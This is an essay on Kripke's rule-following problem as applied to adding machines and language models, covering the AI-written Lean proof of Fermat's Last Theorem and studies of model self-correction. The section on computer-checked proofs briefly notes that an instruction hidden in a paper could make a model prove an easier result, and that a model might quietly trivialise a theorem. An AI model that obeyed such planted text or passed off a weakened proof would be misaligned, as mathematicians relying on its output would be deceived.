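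The philosopher Jared Warren proposed a more careful version in 2020. It covers only normal situations, in which nothing such as drink or exhaustion clouds a person's thinking. There she must give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the ratio of other answers to sums must tend towards zero as she answers more problems. Warren defined normal situations without mentioning meaning or rules, to avoid circularity.

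The encyclopedia's objection is that Smith's problem can recur. A clear-headed person might mean some other function by "plus" and give the sum by mistake. To exclude every such function, the definition of a normal situation would apparently have to include the condition that the person means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Warren's conditions are also hard to apply to machines. If the adding machine gets one short sum in fifty wrong for as long as it runs, the ratio of wrong to right answers settles near 1 to 49 rather than approaching zero. The machine therefore passes only if its mistakes come from interference, and nobody has said what the equivalent of drunkenness would be in a machine. With language models, we would have to decide which settings are normal. GPT-5, for example, added much more accurately on its maximal reasoning setting than on its minimal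 one. If we call the maximal setting normal because it produces more correct sums, we have already chosen addition as the rule.

The philosopher Henry Jackman thinks that Kripke's objections work only if each meaning depends on a single disposition. Jackman holds that a person's dispositions together determine all her meanings. Someone who answered 5 for 68 + 57 might also subtract 57 from 125 and get 68, and count 125 marbles after combining heaps of 68 and 57. Those other responses would be good evidence that 5 was a mistake. On this view, an adding machine is a harder case than a language model because it only prints totals, so there are no other kinds of response to check them against.

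### Choosing a target for an AI system

In practice, people call outputs wrong without first resolving Kripke's problem about rule-following. They usually judge by what they want the system for, what its designers intended, what training rewarded or which description of its behavior is simplest, and these standards can conflict.

The designers' intention works well as a standard for judging a pocket calculator's output. Its makers meant it to add, so it should print 125 for 68 + 57, and they would replace one that printed 5. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the makers meant addition. But intention is weak evidence about the rule a system actually follows. If developers intend a network to add but accidentally train it on sums worked out without carrying, it will print 28 for 19 + 19. That output is wrong by their standard, but the network may have learned exactly the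 rule in its training examples. Developers of a large language model may also have had no particular intention about most of what it can do.

The behavior that training rewards is more closely tied to the system itself, because training shapes the weights. The first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting text, and text contains errors. If one in a hundred sums of a certain kind in the training text is wrong, and nothing in the context shows which ones, an ideal predictor will give the wrong totals a combined probability of 1%. This stage therefore rewards matching what people write, which only approximates addition.

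Later training with a program that checks the answers removes that problem, but the checking program has limits too. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that Google's calculator gave 0 as the difference between 999,999,999,999,999 and 999,999,999,999,998, and attribute this to the way it handles large numbers. A model that learned subtraction from such a grader would be rewarded for following a rule that, like quaddition, departs from the ordinary one for some numbers. Even a perfect grader can check only finitely many answers, and countless functions fit those answers but differ on other inputs.

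Choosing the simplest description seems to exclude such functions. Quaddition needs an extra clause, and if that clause affects only sums that nobody has tried, it lengthens the description of the record without removing any exceptions. But simplicity does not always favour addition. Brown's description of the adding machine's record was much shorter than Jones's, because one clause about 37 replaced a hundred exceptions. By this measure the machine follows Brown's rule, and its odd answers for 37 are not mistakes. Jones could reply that addition alone is a simpler rule than addition with a clause. But "always print 100" is simpler still, so a description's length has to include the exceptions to its rule, and when all of them are included, Brown's description is shorter.

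In a related answer to Kripke, the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others. He thought adding is a better candidate for what someone intends than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing in some cases and something else in the rest. Boghossian could see no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright raised a different objection to appeals to simplicity, that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the best explanation of their past sums. This objection carries less weight for AI systems, since few people would accept a model's own report of which rule it follows. Lewis's answer works better for sums nobody has tried than for Brown, whose extra clause describes mistakes the machine really makes.

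The remaining option is to let the target rule depend on what people want from the machine. A shopkeeper needs correct totals, so he will count every wrong one as a mistake. A technician who wants to predict the machine's outputs will prefer Brown's rule. Both can be right, as long as neither claims theirs is the only rule the machine follows.

Dennett accepted this kind of indeterminacy in people's beliefs as well as in artefacts such as his vending machine in Panama. He need not take the original quaddition seriously, because it predicts an answer to 68 + 57 that anyone can check. But he could accept that nothing determines which rule a system follows when the candidates never differ in practice, or when one is simple with many exceptions and the other is complicated with few.

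This position is consistent, but it weakens the claim that a machine follows a rule because it approximates that rule. The adding machine comes close to addition and even closer to Brown's rule, so closeness alone does not show that addition is the rule it is imperfectly following. If the shopkeeper's purposes determine which rule that is, then "it adds but sometimes slips" is partly a statement about the shopkeeper. Such a statement is enough for deciding whether to trust the till, but it does not explain why the machine prints what it prints.

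### Whether language models have the right rules of proof

Tanswell and Berg apply Kripke's argument to mathematical proofs. They imagine a future in which language models write proofs so reliably that they pass every test. They argue that mathematicians would still not be entitled to trust the models as they trust one another, because the models learned from finitely many examples and may have generalized from them to unfamiliar concepts or rules of inference. For instance, a model might have learned a version of addition in which 2 + 2 is 5 on the 1,389th line of a proof and 4 everywhere else. Checking other lines would not reveal this.

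Kripke asks whether there is any fact about which rule a system follows. Tanswell and Berg instead assume that language models follow no rules at all, and use quaddition to show that a model's use of a symbol could depart from mathematicians' use at any point. They compare trust in a reliable model to trust in the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random trials to check whether a number is prime. Each trial misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so after forty independent trials the chance of missing it is less than one in 10²⁴. Mathematicians are happy to rely on such results but do not call them proofs.

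An obvious objection is that human mathematicians also learned from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have similar brains and cultures, and that long experience shows they rarely extend the examples in different ways. Language models, by contrast, have already behaved in strange and unpredictable ways. They therefore present their argument as a specific worry about models rather than a general sceptical argument.

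That reply is in some tension with the imagined future. Most of the strange behaviour that Tanswell and Berg cite comes from 2023 models such as GPT-4, and they acknowledge that later models do much better. If models became perfectly reliable, there would be far less evidence that they use deviant concepts, and the worry would come closer to the general scepticism that Tanswell and Berg disown. The difference in biology and upbringing between models and people would remain, which gives some reason for caution but does not show that any particular model has gone wrong.

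Tanswell and Berg also argue that checking a model's proofs cannot fill the gap, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors in work that is usually fine. Mathematicians have learned where their colleagues tend to go wrong, but a model might make a mistake in a routine passage that no competent author would get wrong. The model's fluent style makes such mistakes harder to spot, and as it becomes more reliable, they become rarer and so easier to miss.

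Checking by computer has a different weakness, because proof-checking programs read only formal languages and a language model must first translate the ordinary proof. The program may reject a correct proof because the translation is wrong, or accept a translation in which the model has made the theorem trivial, added an assumption or argued in a circle. Someone could also hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to output a valid proof of an easier result. A person would therefore have to check the formal version, which may be harder to read than the original. Tanswell and Berg conclude that neither people nor computers can give a model's proof the justification that a human proof has.

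### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a complete version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line against fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running on its language model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. They worked largely on their own, though a researcher occasionally advised them on priorities.

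The checks address most of Tanswell and Berg's worries about translation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote everything else, in 29,511 theorems that lead up to it. The team recompiled the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if the final theorem had relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement. So to know what the agents proved, a person needs to understand only that one line and the standard definitions behind it, and can rely on the computer to check the 13 million lines.

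Deviant concepts in the middle of the proof cannot change this result, because a strange definition would either have made a later step fail or been good enough for the purpose. But the worry still applies to anyone who uses an intermediate result outside the proof. The agents named some of the proof's theorems after mathematicians such as Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, but according to Claude's own assessment, these are restricted versions that nobody should cite as the general theorems. People would also have much more to check if a theorem's statement needed many new definitions.

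Lean is a program on a physical machine, so Kripke's question arises for it too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. People call this a bug because they know which rules Lean's developers meant it to apply, though one could also say that those versions perfectly followed a more permissive set of rules. Running a second checker that other people wrote independently is good protection against such bugs. Anthropic did this with a program called nanoda, which accepted every part of Claude's proof.

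An exact checker does not make the system that wrote the proof exact. Suppose the writer gets each theorem right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Without a checker, its chance of getting all 29,511 right would be 0.98²⁹⁵¹¹, or about one in 10²⁵⁹. With a checker that rejects every faulty attempt, the writer could try again after each rejection and would need about 600 extra attempts in all. The finished proof would be flawless, but the writer would still only approximate the rules of proof, with an error rate of 2%.

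The finished proof also doesn't show how its writer works. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, but no guidance from a researcher during the run. Their proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one. Lean accepts both proofs because every step fits its rules, and it would accept either one even if the writer had typed it at random.

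Random typing would almost certainly fail, so the agents must be very good at producing steps that fit the rules, even in areas of mathematics where no one had written a formal proof for them to copy. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

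The proof also weakens Tanswell and Berg's conclusion about trust. They argue that past reliability cannot guarantee the next output. Mathematicians using Lean don't have to rely on past reliability, because Lean checks each new proof. If a model did write that 2 + 2 is 5 on line 1,389, Lean would reject that line. People can therefore trust a proof that Lean accepts without knowing which rule the model follows, or whether it follows one.

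The agents' working notes are better evidence on that question than the finished proof. On the last day, Claude approved a lemma by cancelling a function from both sides of an equation. A function can be cancelled only if it meets a certain condition, just as one can go from 3a = 3b to a = b but not from 0a = 0b to a = b. This function did not meet the condition. After another agent objected, Claude rechecked the argument, explained why the cancellation was wrong and decided to post a correction. Earlier that evening, in a different task, Claude had started to make the same kind of mistake but then stated the condition correctly and redid the calculation.

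This looks more like a slip than a deviant rule, because a system whose rule allowed cancelling in every case would have had no reason to stop. It is also a mistake a mathematics student might make, not the alien kind Tanswell and Berg feared. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they cannot show how often it cancels correctly. Finding that out would require examining its rejected attempts, which the finished proof leaves out.

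## Whether following a rule requires recognising mistakes

Claude gave some evidence about which rule it had been following when it went back over its lemma and explained why the cancellation was wrong. A similar test might settle the dispute between Jones and Brown over the adding machine, whose totals are ten too low whenever the first number is 37. Suppose the machine has a button that makes it check its last answer, and it has just printed 52 for 37 + 25. If it changes 52 to 62, and leaves correct totals alone, then 52 was a mistake by the machine's own standard. If it confirms 52, Brown's rule fits it better. Many philosophers go further and hold that a system follows a rule only if it can break the rule, recognise that it has done so and correct the error.

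### Bennett's bees

Jonathan Bennett developed this requirement step by step in his first book, *Rationality* (1964). A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and dances, and the angle and length of the dance indicate the food's direction and distance. Bennett asked what one would have to add to the bees before their dances amounted to something like human talk. Dennett retraces Bennett's argument in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*.

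Bennett described the dances of real bees as "covered by rules", since an observer who knows the code can say which dance goes with which patch of flowers. The bees themselves do not have the rules. Bennett argued that a creature must be able to break a rule to have it. But a bee that dances north when the food is south may only be an exception to the observer's description, like a planet that strays from its ellipse. So Bennett imagined bees that also respond to breaches, making some recognisable movement if and only if they have just watched a dance, or a flight after a dance, that they know breaks the rules. He called this denial behaviour, and nobody can describe what triggers it without mentioning the rules.

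Next he added dances about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food, all made of reusable parts. A bee that knows the rules can then announce future danger at a certain place, even if no bee has performed that dance before.

Having reasons requires still more. If any bee could deny any claim without challenge, a single irresponsible bee could destroy the hive's stock of reasons, so the bees must be able to criticise denials. Bennett wanted a special kind of denial that a bee performs when and only when it knows that another bee has given a bad reason. Such a bee must grasp that a form of argument is good or bad in every case, whether or not the bee accepts the claim at issue. An adding machine that flagged all its wrong totals and no right ones would have taken only the first of these steps.

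### Doing things for reasons and having reasons

Bennett concluded that real bees have no reasons for dancing as they do, so their dances are not really symbols. Dennett thinks this overlooks that animals can do things for reasons they don't themselves have. For example, some gazelles leap high into the air while a predator is chasing them. Only strong gazelles can do this, so the leap is a reliable sign that the chase will probably fail, and predators do well to pick another target. That is why gazelles leap, although neither animal needs to understand it. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale. The bees' dance has one too, because it communicates where the food is.

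He adds that Bennett's hard line would exclude young children, who perform thousands of speech acts before they show clear evidence of having reasons for what they say. This objection seems fair, since children could hardly learn to give reasons before they had talked for some time without them.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already described this middle ground in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), also using the bees' dance. He placed behaviour that occurs because of a pattern, although the creature does not aim at it, between behaviour that merely happens to fit a pattern and behaviour intended to fit one. Each turn in the dance occurs because dances of that form helped earlier bees to survive. In later work he treated children's first words similarly, with parents taking the place of natural selection. They know how the child ought to speak and encourage or correct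 her, so her speech comes to fit a norm that only they have in mind.

Training shapes a language model in much the same way, with the people who rank its answers acting as the parents. For Sellars, such training was only the first stage of learning a language. The child becomes a full speaker when she can criticise what she and others say, and so can teach the language as well as learn it.

### Custom, agreement and being held to account

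Wittgenstein thought that a rule-follower needs more than a history of training. A signpost does not force anyone to walk towards its tip rather than its tail. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, quotes Wittgenstein as saying that a person goes by a signpost only if "there exists a regular use of sign-posts, a custom". Teachers pass customs on through examples, agreement, rejection, and gestures that mean "go on like this".

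Wittgenstein also imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. The diarist cannot check whether today's sensation is the same one, so whatever seems right to him will count as right. Wittgenstein concluded that "S" has no correct use. The button on the adding machine raises a related problem, because if the same faulty circuit does both the sum and the check, the machine will confirm all its mistakes. Bennett's bees avoid this problem because one bee judges another's dance.

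In his communal solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if his wrong answers look like mistakes in a shared procedure. This is useful because, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who wants five apples needs to know which grocers will count as she does. Language models do fairly well by this standard, since the misaligned digits and missed carries that Bie and colleagues found are mistakes a schoolchild might make. An answer of 5 for 68 + 57 would not look like a mistake in the shared procedure.

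A serious objection is that the standard for saying "Jones means addition" is itself a rule. If no fact determines which rule anyone follows, then no fact determines which standard the community is applying to Jones. Agreement also seems to be the wrong test of correctness, since 19 + 19 would still be 38 even if everyone in a village forgot to carry.

Others have kept the social element but changed its role. Claudine Verheggen holds that a speaker must have communicated with someone, because that is how she becomes aware that she could be mistaken, but she need not use words as her community does. For Robert Brandom, the social element is accountability. Someone who asserts that 68 and 57 make 125 takes on a commitment. Other people can ask what entitles her to it, hold her to its consequences, such as what she owes on a bill, and stop relying on her if she cannot defend it. Everyone in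 the conversation keeps score of what the others are committed to and entitled to, and Brandom explains meaning through these scores.

According to Hannah Ginsborg, to mean addition a person must be disposed to give certain answers and must take each of them to be appropriate, in a basic sense that does not depend on already grasping a rule. A person could meet this condition without other people, but it is hard to test on a machine, because a language model can easily print that its answer is appropriate whether or not it takes it to be so.

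### How creatures could come to follow rules

Pettit tries to explain how creatures with no rules could have acquired them. On his account, a rule-follower consciously tries to get things right and realises that she may fail. An air conditioner controls a room's temperature by keeping it within limits despite draughts. A rule-follower controls her judgements in a similar way, but on purpose. She need not pay attention all the time, just as a cowboy can stroll along singing behind his herd if he would notice a stray and bring it back. She can also rely mostly on habit if an odd result would make her stop and think, as when she bites into what she took for a tomato and finds that it is a pepper.

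Pettit's imaginary creatures reach this point in three stages. At first they are only sensitive to patterns, like a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors. The pigeon recognises new triangles, but it has no thoughts about triangles in general. Then the creatures begin to hunt together. To propose a hunt, they have to think about kinds of animal, and they invent words for them, such as "tigroo". If two of them disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, each can go by her own reaction and walk away, with no reason to suspect that she is wrong.

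Teaching changes this because a teacher and a pupil must assume that they are trying to pick out the same kind of animal. If they disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. They look for a cause, such as distance or poor eyesight, and ask what most others would say. In most cases, Pettit treats the majority's answer only as evidence of the correct one, so the majority can be wrong, unlike the village that forgets to carry. A colour-blind person, for example, defers to other people about red because they are more likely to see the colour properly.

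He concedes that a solitary creature might notice its own judgements varying, work out what was interfering with them and try to allow for it, though he thinks this unlikely. But if it is possible at all, following a rule does not require other people, even though creatures usually learn to correct themselves through them. A machine that can check its own work might then be able to follow a rule without other people.

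### Whether language models stand outside the practice

*Asymmetric Communication* draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that language models don't take part in the practices that determine what is correct. When a person uses a model, only the person judges whether an output is right, only people answer for the consequences, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. Better models would be more persuasive, but the paper argues that all three conditions would still hold.

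*Asymmetric Communication* denies that training by human correction is a counterexample. It argues that such training turns people's judgements into a signal, but people still do the judging, and the model does not take in the reasons for their preferences. Evidence that models can monitor their own states would not change this conclusion either. The paper holds that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction one, and that no behaviour could establish that a model occupies such a position. It leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in one.

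This is a good argument that models are not accountable. The person who signs a tax return is responsible for the total, whatever software she used. But in familiar cases, people follow rules without being accountable to anyone. A six-year-old is not responsible for anybody's accounts, but she can still carry the one because that is the rule. A castaway who learned arithmetic at school keeps adding after everyone who could correct her has gone. Both learned from people who do arithmetic, but this doesn't distinguish them from the model, which also got its training from people.

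The claim that only people judge correctness also fits a chat with a model better than it fits the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where one agent objected to a lemma and Claude then withdrew its approval. *Asymmetric Communication* would say that exchanges between models get their standing from the people who eventually oversee them. This view is consistent, but it means no evidence about a machine could bear on whether the machine takes part. The view therefore cannot settle whether the machine adds because of the rule, which is at least partly a question about the machine.

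*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Its artificial agents, trained by reward on a shared task, came to use particular signals consistently to encode their own states, without being given a rule for doing so. The paper argues that the reward supplied the practice and its public criteria of correctness. Bennett would have asked whether an agent ever responds to a misused signal as a misuse. Training by reward does not require this, because reward can correct the agents from outside, as natural selection corrects bees.

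### Correction without help

Researchers can test whether models respond to mistakes as mistakes. They have to separate corrections a model makes unaided from those it makes after someone points out a problem, because a model that revises whenever a person objects may only be complying.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers with no outside information. In one task, the model had to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula was true. A correct assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Reconsidering raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. On the multiple-choice part of a difficult reasoning benchmark, the same two models were very slightly less accurate after reconsidering.

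Net accuracy conceals how often a model spoils a right answer. The rates that Stav and colleagues report for each kind of change make it possible to work out what share of its wrong answers each model repaired and what share of its right answers it spoiled:

| Model | Formulas: wrong answers repaired | Formulas: right answers spoiled | Multiple choice: wrong answers repaired | Multiple choice: right answers spoiled |
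| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

Changing an answer without knowing whether it is right always makes a right answer wrong, but only sometimes corrects a wrong one. The multiple-choice figures for Mistral Large and Claude Haiku are therefore roughly what we would expect if the models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The models came much closer to Bennett's "if and only if" on the formulas, where they could check the answer against each condition in turn. The comparison is imperfect because in the multiple-choice task the models also wrote a critique before revising.

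Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models that miss their own errors lack the knowledge to catch them. He presented the same error in two ways. In one condition, the user's message contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

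A model that reached the right answer after 80% of users' errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because 28 is 65% lower than 80. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, so on average they were much less likely to reach the right answer after their own errors than after users' errors.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word does not point out a mistake, so the models must already have had much of the ability to correct errors, although someone else chose when they used it. Tsui traced the problem to training examples, which seldom show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training one small model on 5,306 examples rich in such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long solutions before they answer, had little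 or no blind spot. On Pettit's account, the other models could recognise mistakes but were not watching for them.

Tsui planted these errors, so 64.5% is not the rate at which models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. When he put errors that models had really made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

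Catching a mistake also doesn't prove that a system has consulted the rule. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short worked problems, some with an error, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The best model judged 99% of its pairs of flawed and correct solutions accurately. But each flawed solution gave the wrong result in only one of the two places it appeared, so a model could catch the error by noticing that 13 and 16 differ. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the networks and found that the models relied heavily on components that compare numbers in this way, and that the checking mostly took place before the network had finished working out the sum. Such a check detects addition errors only when they leave a mismatch, which is less than Bennett required of his bees, who had to know that a dance broke the rules.

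### Correction after outside feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much simulated user feedback helps models correct errors. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model plant four kinds of error, one per copy, to produce 2,000 flawed answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the answers with and without feedback. The larger one, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, so nearly half of its success with feedback depended on that feedback.

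On 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because the automated grader often disagreed with human annotators about real conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the larger model judge pairs of revisions by the smaller one, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the error. It preferred the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the original error unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback, so its judgement was weaker where its performance was weaker. The adding machine that uses the same faulty circuit to add and to check its sums is the extreme case. An independent check is therefore valuable, even if following a rule does not require one.

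Models do not always adopt the corrections they receive. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model with access to nearly complete correct solutions gave other models targeted feedback on their failed attempts. Even after several rounds, the accuracy of the models receiving feedback levelled off below what they would have reached had they used all of it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) infers that small models that fail with the best possible help would also fail without it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from both unaided and aided correction, with steadier results when models could consult outside sources.

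### Whether the correction has to matter to the system

A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, but a cold room does not matter to it. John Haugeland thought machines lacked this kind of concern, and wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed the point with chess. A chess player detects illegal moves and also refuses to tolerate them, because if players allowed any move there would be no game and no bishops, only pieces of wood. On this view, a system that merely responds to a certain signal with a correction is not holding itself to a standard.

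Ordinary cases suggest that following a rule does not require a feeling of concern. A bored clerk may not care whether the total is right, yet he follows the rule of addition as much as his conscientious colleague. Haugeland could answer that the clerk is still committed to the rule if he would not let stand a wrong total he had noticed. But then caring is a readiness to act in certain ways, which researchers can look for in a machine. They could test whether a model checks its work unprompted, keeps a right answer when a user insists it is wrong, and revises conclusions that rested on a mistake. Constant revision would not be a good sign. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku changed its clue on about 99% of turns when it reconsidered, and its score fell.

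If caring has to be felt, the dispute is again about consciousness, and studies of self-correction are irrelevant to it. If readiness to correct mistakes is enough, the reason for a correction seems to matter. A system that changes an answer because the answer conflicts with the rule gives stronger evidence that it follows the rule than one that changes it because a user complained or because two numbers do not match.

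It is still doubtful that a rule-follower must be able to recognise mistakes. Checking a sum involves adding, so if adding required the ability to check, checking would require the ability to check the check, and so on. Bennett's bees, whose denials can themselves be denied, show the start of this regress. The regress stops if a single ability covers both adding and every level of checking, but then the ability to apply the rule comes first, and recognising mistakes is one use of it. A pupil with one of Brown and VanLehn's bugs, who never carries, may carefully check 19 + 19 = 28 and find nothing wrong. His failure to see the mistake is some evidence that he is following a rule, though not the one his teacher meant.

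## What a step of reasoning requires

A pupil who checks a sum, and then checks the check, must at some point simply add. Philosophers who study inference face a similar regress and disagree about what stops it. Others have taken up an example from Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), in which someone wakes and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the ground is wet, so she concludes that the ground is wet.

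One thought can lead to another without any reasoning. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the man doesn't regard his own fun as evidence that others suffer. By contrast, a woman who infers that the ground is wet from the fact that it rained takes the rain as her reason for believing it. Theories of inference are meant to explain this difference, and they disagree about whether a system reasons if it usually, but not always, draws the conclusion that logic supports.

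### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Under Boghossian's taking condition, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. She can be wrong about that support. Someone who argues "if it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained" overlooks other causes, such as a sprinkler, but she has still made an inference because she took the premises to support her conclusion.

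Boghossian's argument for the condition starts from what people use the notion of inference for. Someone who infers makes the premises her reason for the conclusion. Others can assess that reason as good or bad and hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is to blame for digesting badly, because digestion isn't something a person does. Boghossian thinks the same would be true of a mere succession of thoughts.

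The condition also explains why a conclusion can follow from the premises and still be badly reasoned. Boghossian's example is someone who jumps from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. Boghossian assumes that the theorem follows from the axioms, but nobody can see in a single step that it does.

One objection is that people draw the conclusion about the wet ground instantly, without thinking about what supports what. Boghossian replies that the taking is tacit. Someone with a new phone follows the instructions for unlocking it step by step. A month later she unlocks it while thinking about something else, but the instructions still guide her, and she can recall them if the phone doesn't unlock. He adds that "so" or "therefore" is always appropriate before the conclusion of even the quickest inference, and he sees no way to explain what those words are for except by appeal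 to the taking.

On this view, accuracy has little to do with whether a system infers. A person who mistakes a fallacy for a valid argument still infers each time she commits it, while a machine that never takes one thing to support another does not infer, even if it prints the right conclusion 98% of the time. Boghossian excludes machines on the ground that people hold only a machine's designers, builders or users responsible. But he says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. He allows that a looser notion, on which states interact because of their content, may well cover animals and machines.

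### The tortoise and the notebook

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as well as writing the *Alice* books, published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Their example came from geometry, but rain will do. The tortoise accepts two premises:

A. It rained.
B. If it rained, the ground is wet.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the conclusion, Z, that the ground is wet, and it challenges Achilles to make it accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook, but the tortoise still asks why it must accept Z, now that it has three premises. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later he is still writing down premises.

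The usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot be just another premise. Someone still has to infer the conclusion from the premises, even after adding the premise that this inference is correct.

This threatens the taking condition. If taking A and B to support Z means believing that they do, the woman has only added C to her list. To use C, she would apparently have to take A, B and C together to support Z, and so on. Treating taking as some other state, such as an insight or a feeling of obviousness, doesn't obviously help. If she needed to appreciate how A and B bear on Z, it is unclear why she wouldn't also need to appreciate how her insight bears on Z.

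Boghossian once thought such problems could not be solved, and now separates two of them. The first is how a reasoner comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If she inferred that they do, that inference would itself require her to take its premises to support its conclusion. He answers that in basic cases she has a vivid impression, not reached by inference, that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The second problem is how taking the premises to support the conclusion leads her to draw it without a further inference. He compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. When it comes to his left, he plays a backhand without having to deduce that he should.

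The tennis example is persuasive, but it weakens the case for the taking condition. If a general intention can produce a particular stroke with no reasoning in between, then at some point the player moves from one state to the next in a way that fits the intention. One can then ask why premises could not lead to a conclusion as directly. Crispin Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's earlier paper, recommended dropping the condition.

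### Rules built into the system

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold that the most basic inferences do not require the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. On their view, the most basic rules of thought are built into the mind rather than written down in it, so the tortoise has no rule to add to its list. A rule is built in if having thoughts that fit its first part leads the system to a thought that fits its second part, provided nothing interferes.

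For the step to count as inference, the rule must also depend on the form of the thoughts. In one example, a thinker goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow". The rule covers anything described by an adjective and a noun, so it would also take the thinker from "This is a red car" to "This is a car". The thoughts therefore need parts that fit together in a definite way, as the words of a sentence do. A picture of a cow lacks this structure, because it can be cut up anywhere and no one way of cutting it is the right one.

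A device with a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would follow a rule of a kind, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not call this inference, because the routine works only for rain. With modus ponens built in, the same device could draw conclusions about any subject on which it has an "if" thought.

They cite evidence that people draw such conclusions without noticing. In one experiment, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be aware of it. This made "q" easier for them to process, but flashing "q" in the same way did not make "p" easier. If people were merely associating the two halves of the sentence, the effect should work in both directions.

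On this account, a system can have a rule it seldom obeys, or obey a rule it doesn't have. For example, a machine with modus ponens built in might have a bad memory that loses one of the premises 70% of the time, so it reaches the right conclusion only 30% of the time. A second machine might lack the rule but have thousands of stored links, such as from rain to wet ground or from fire to smoke, and be right 98% of the time on everyday subjects. Only the first machine infers, and it does so whenever it remembers both premises. A better memory would make it right every time but wouldn't improve the second machine.

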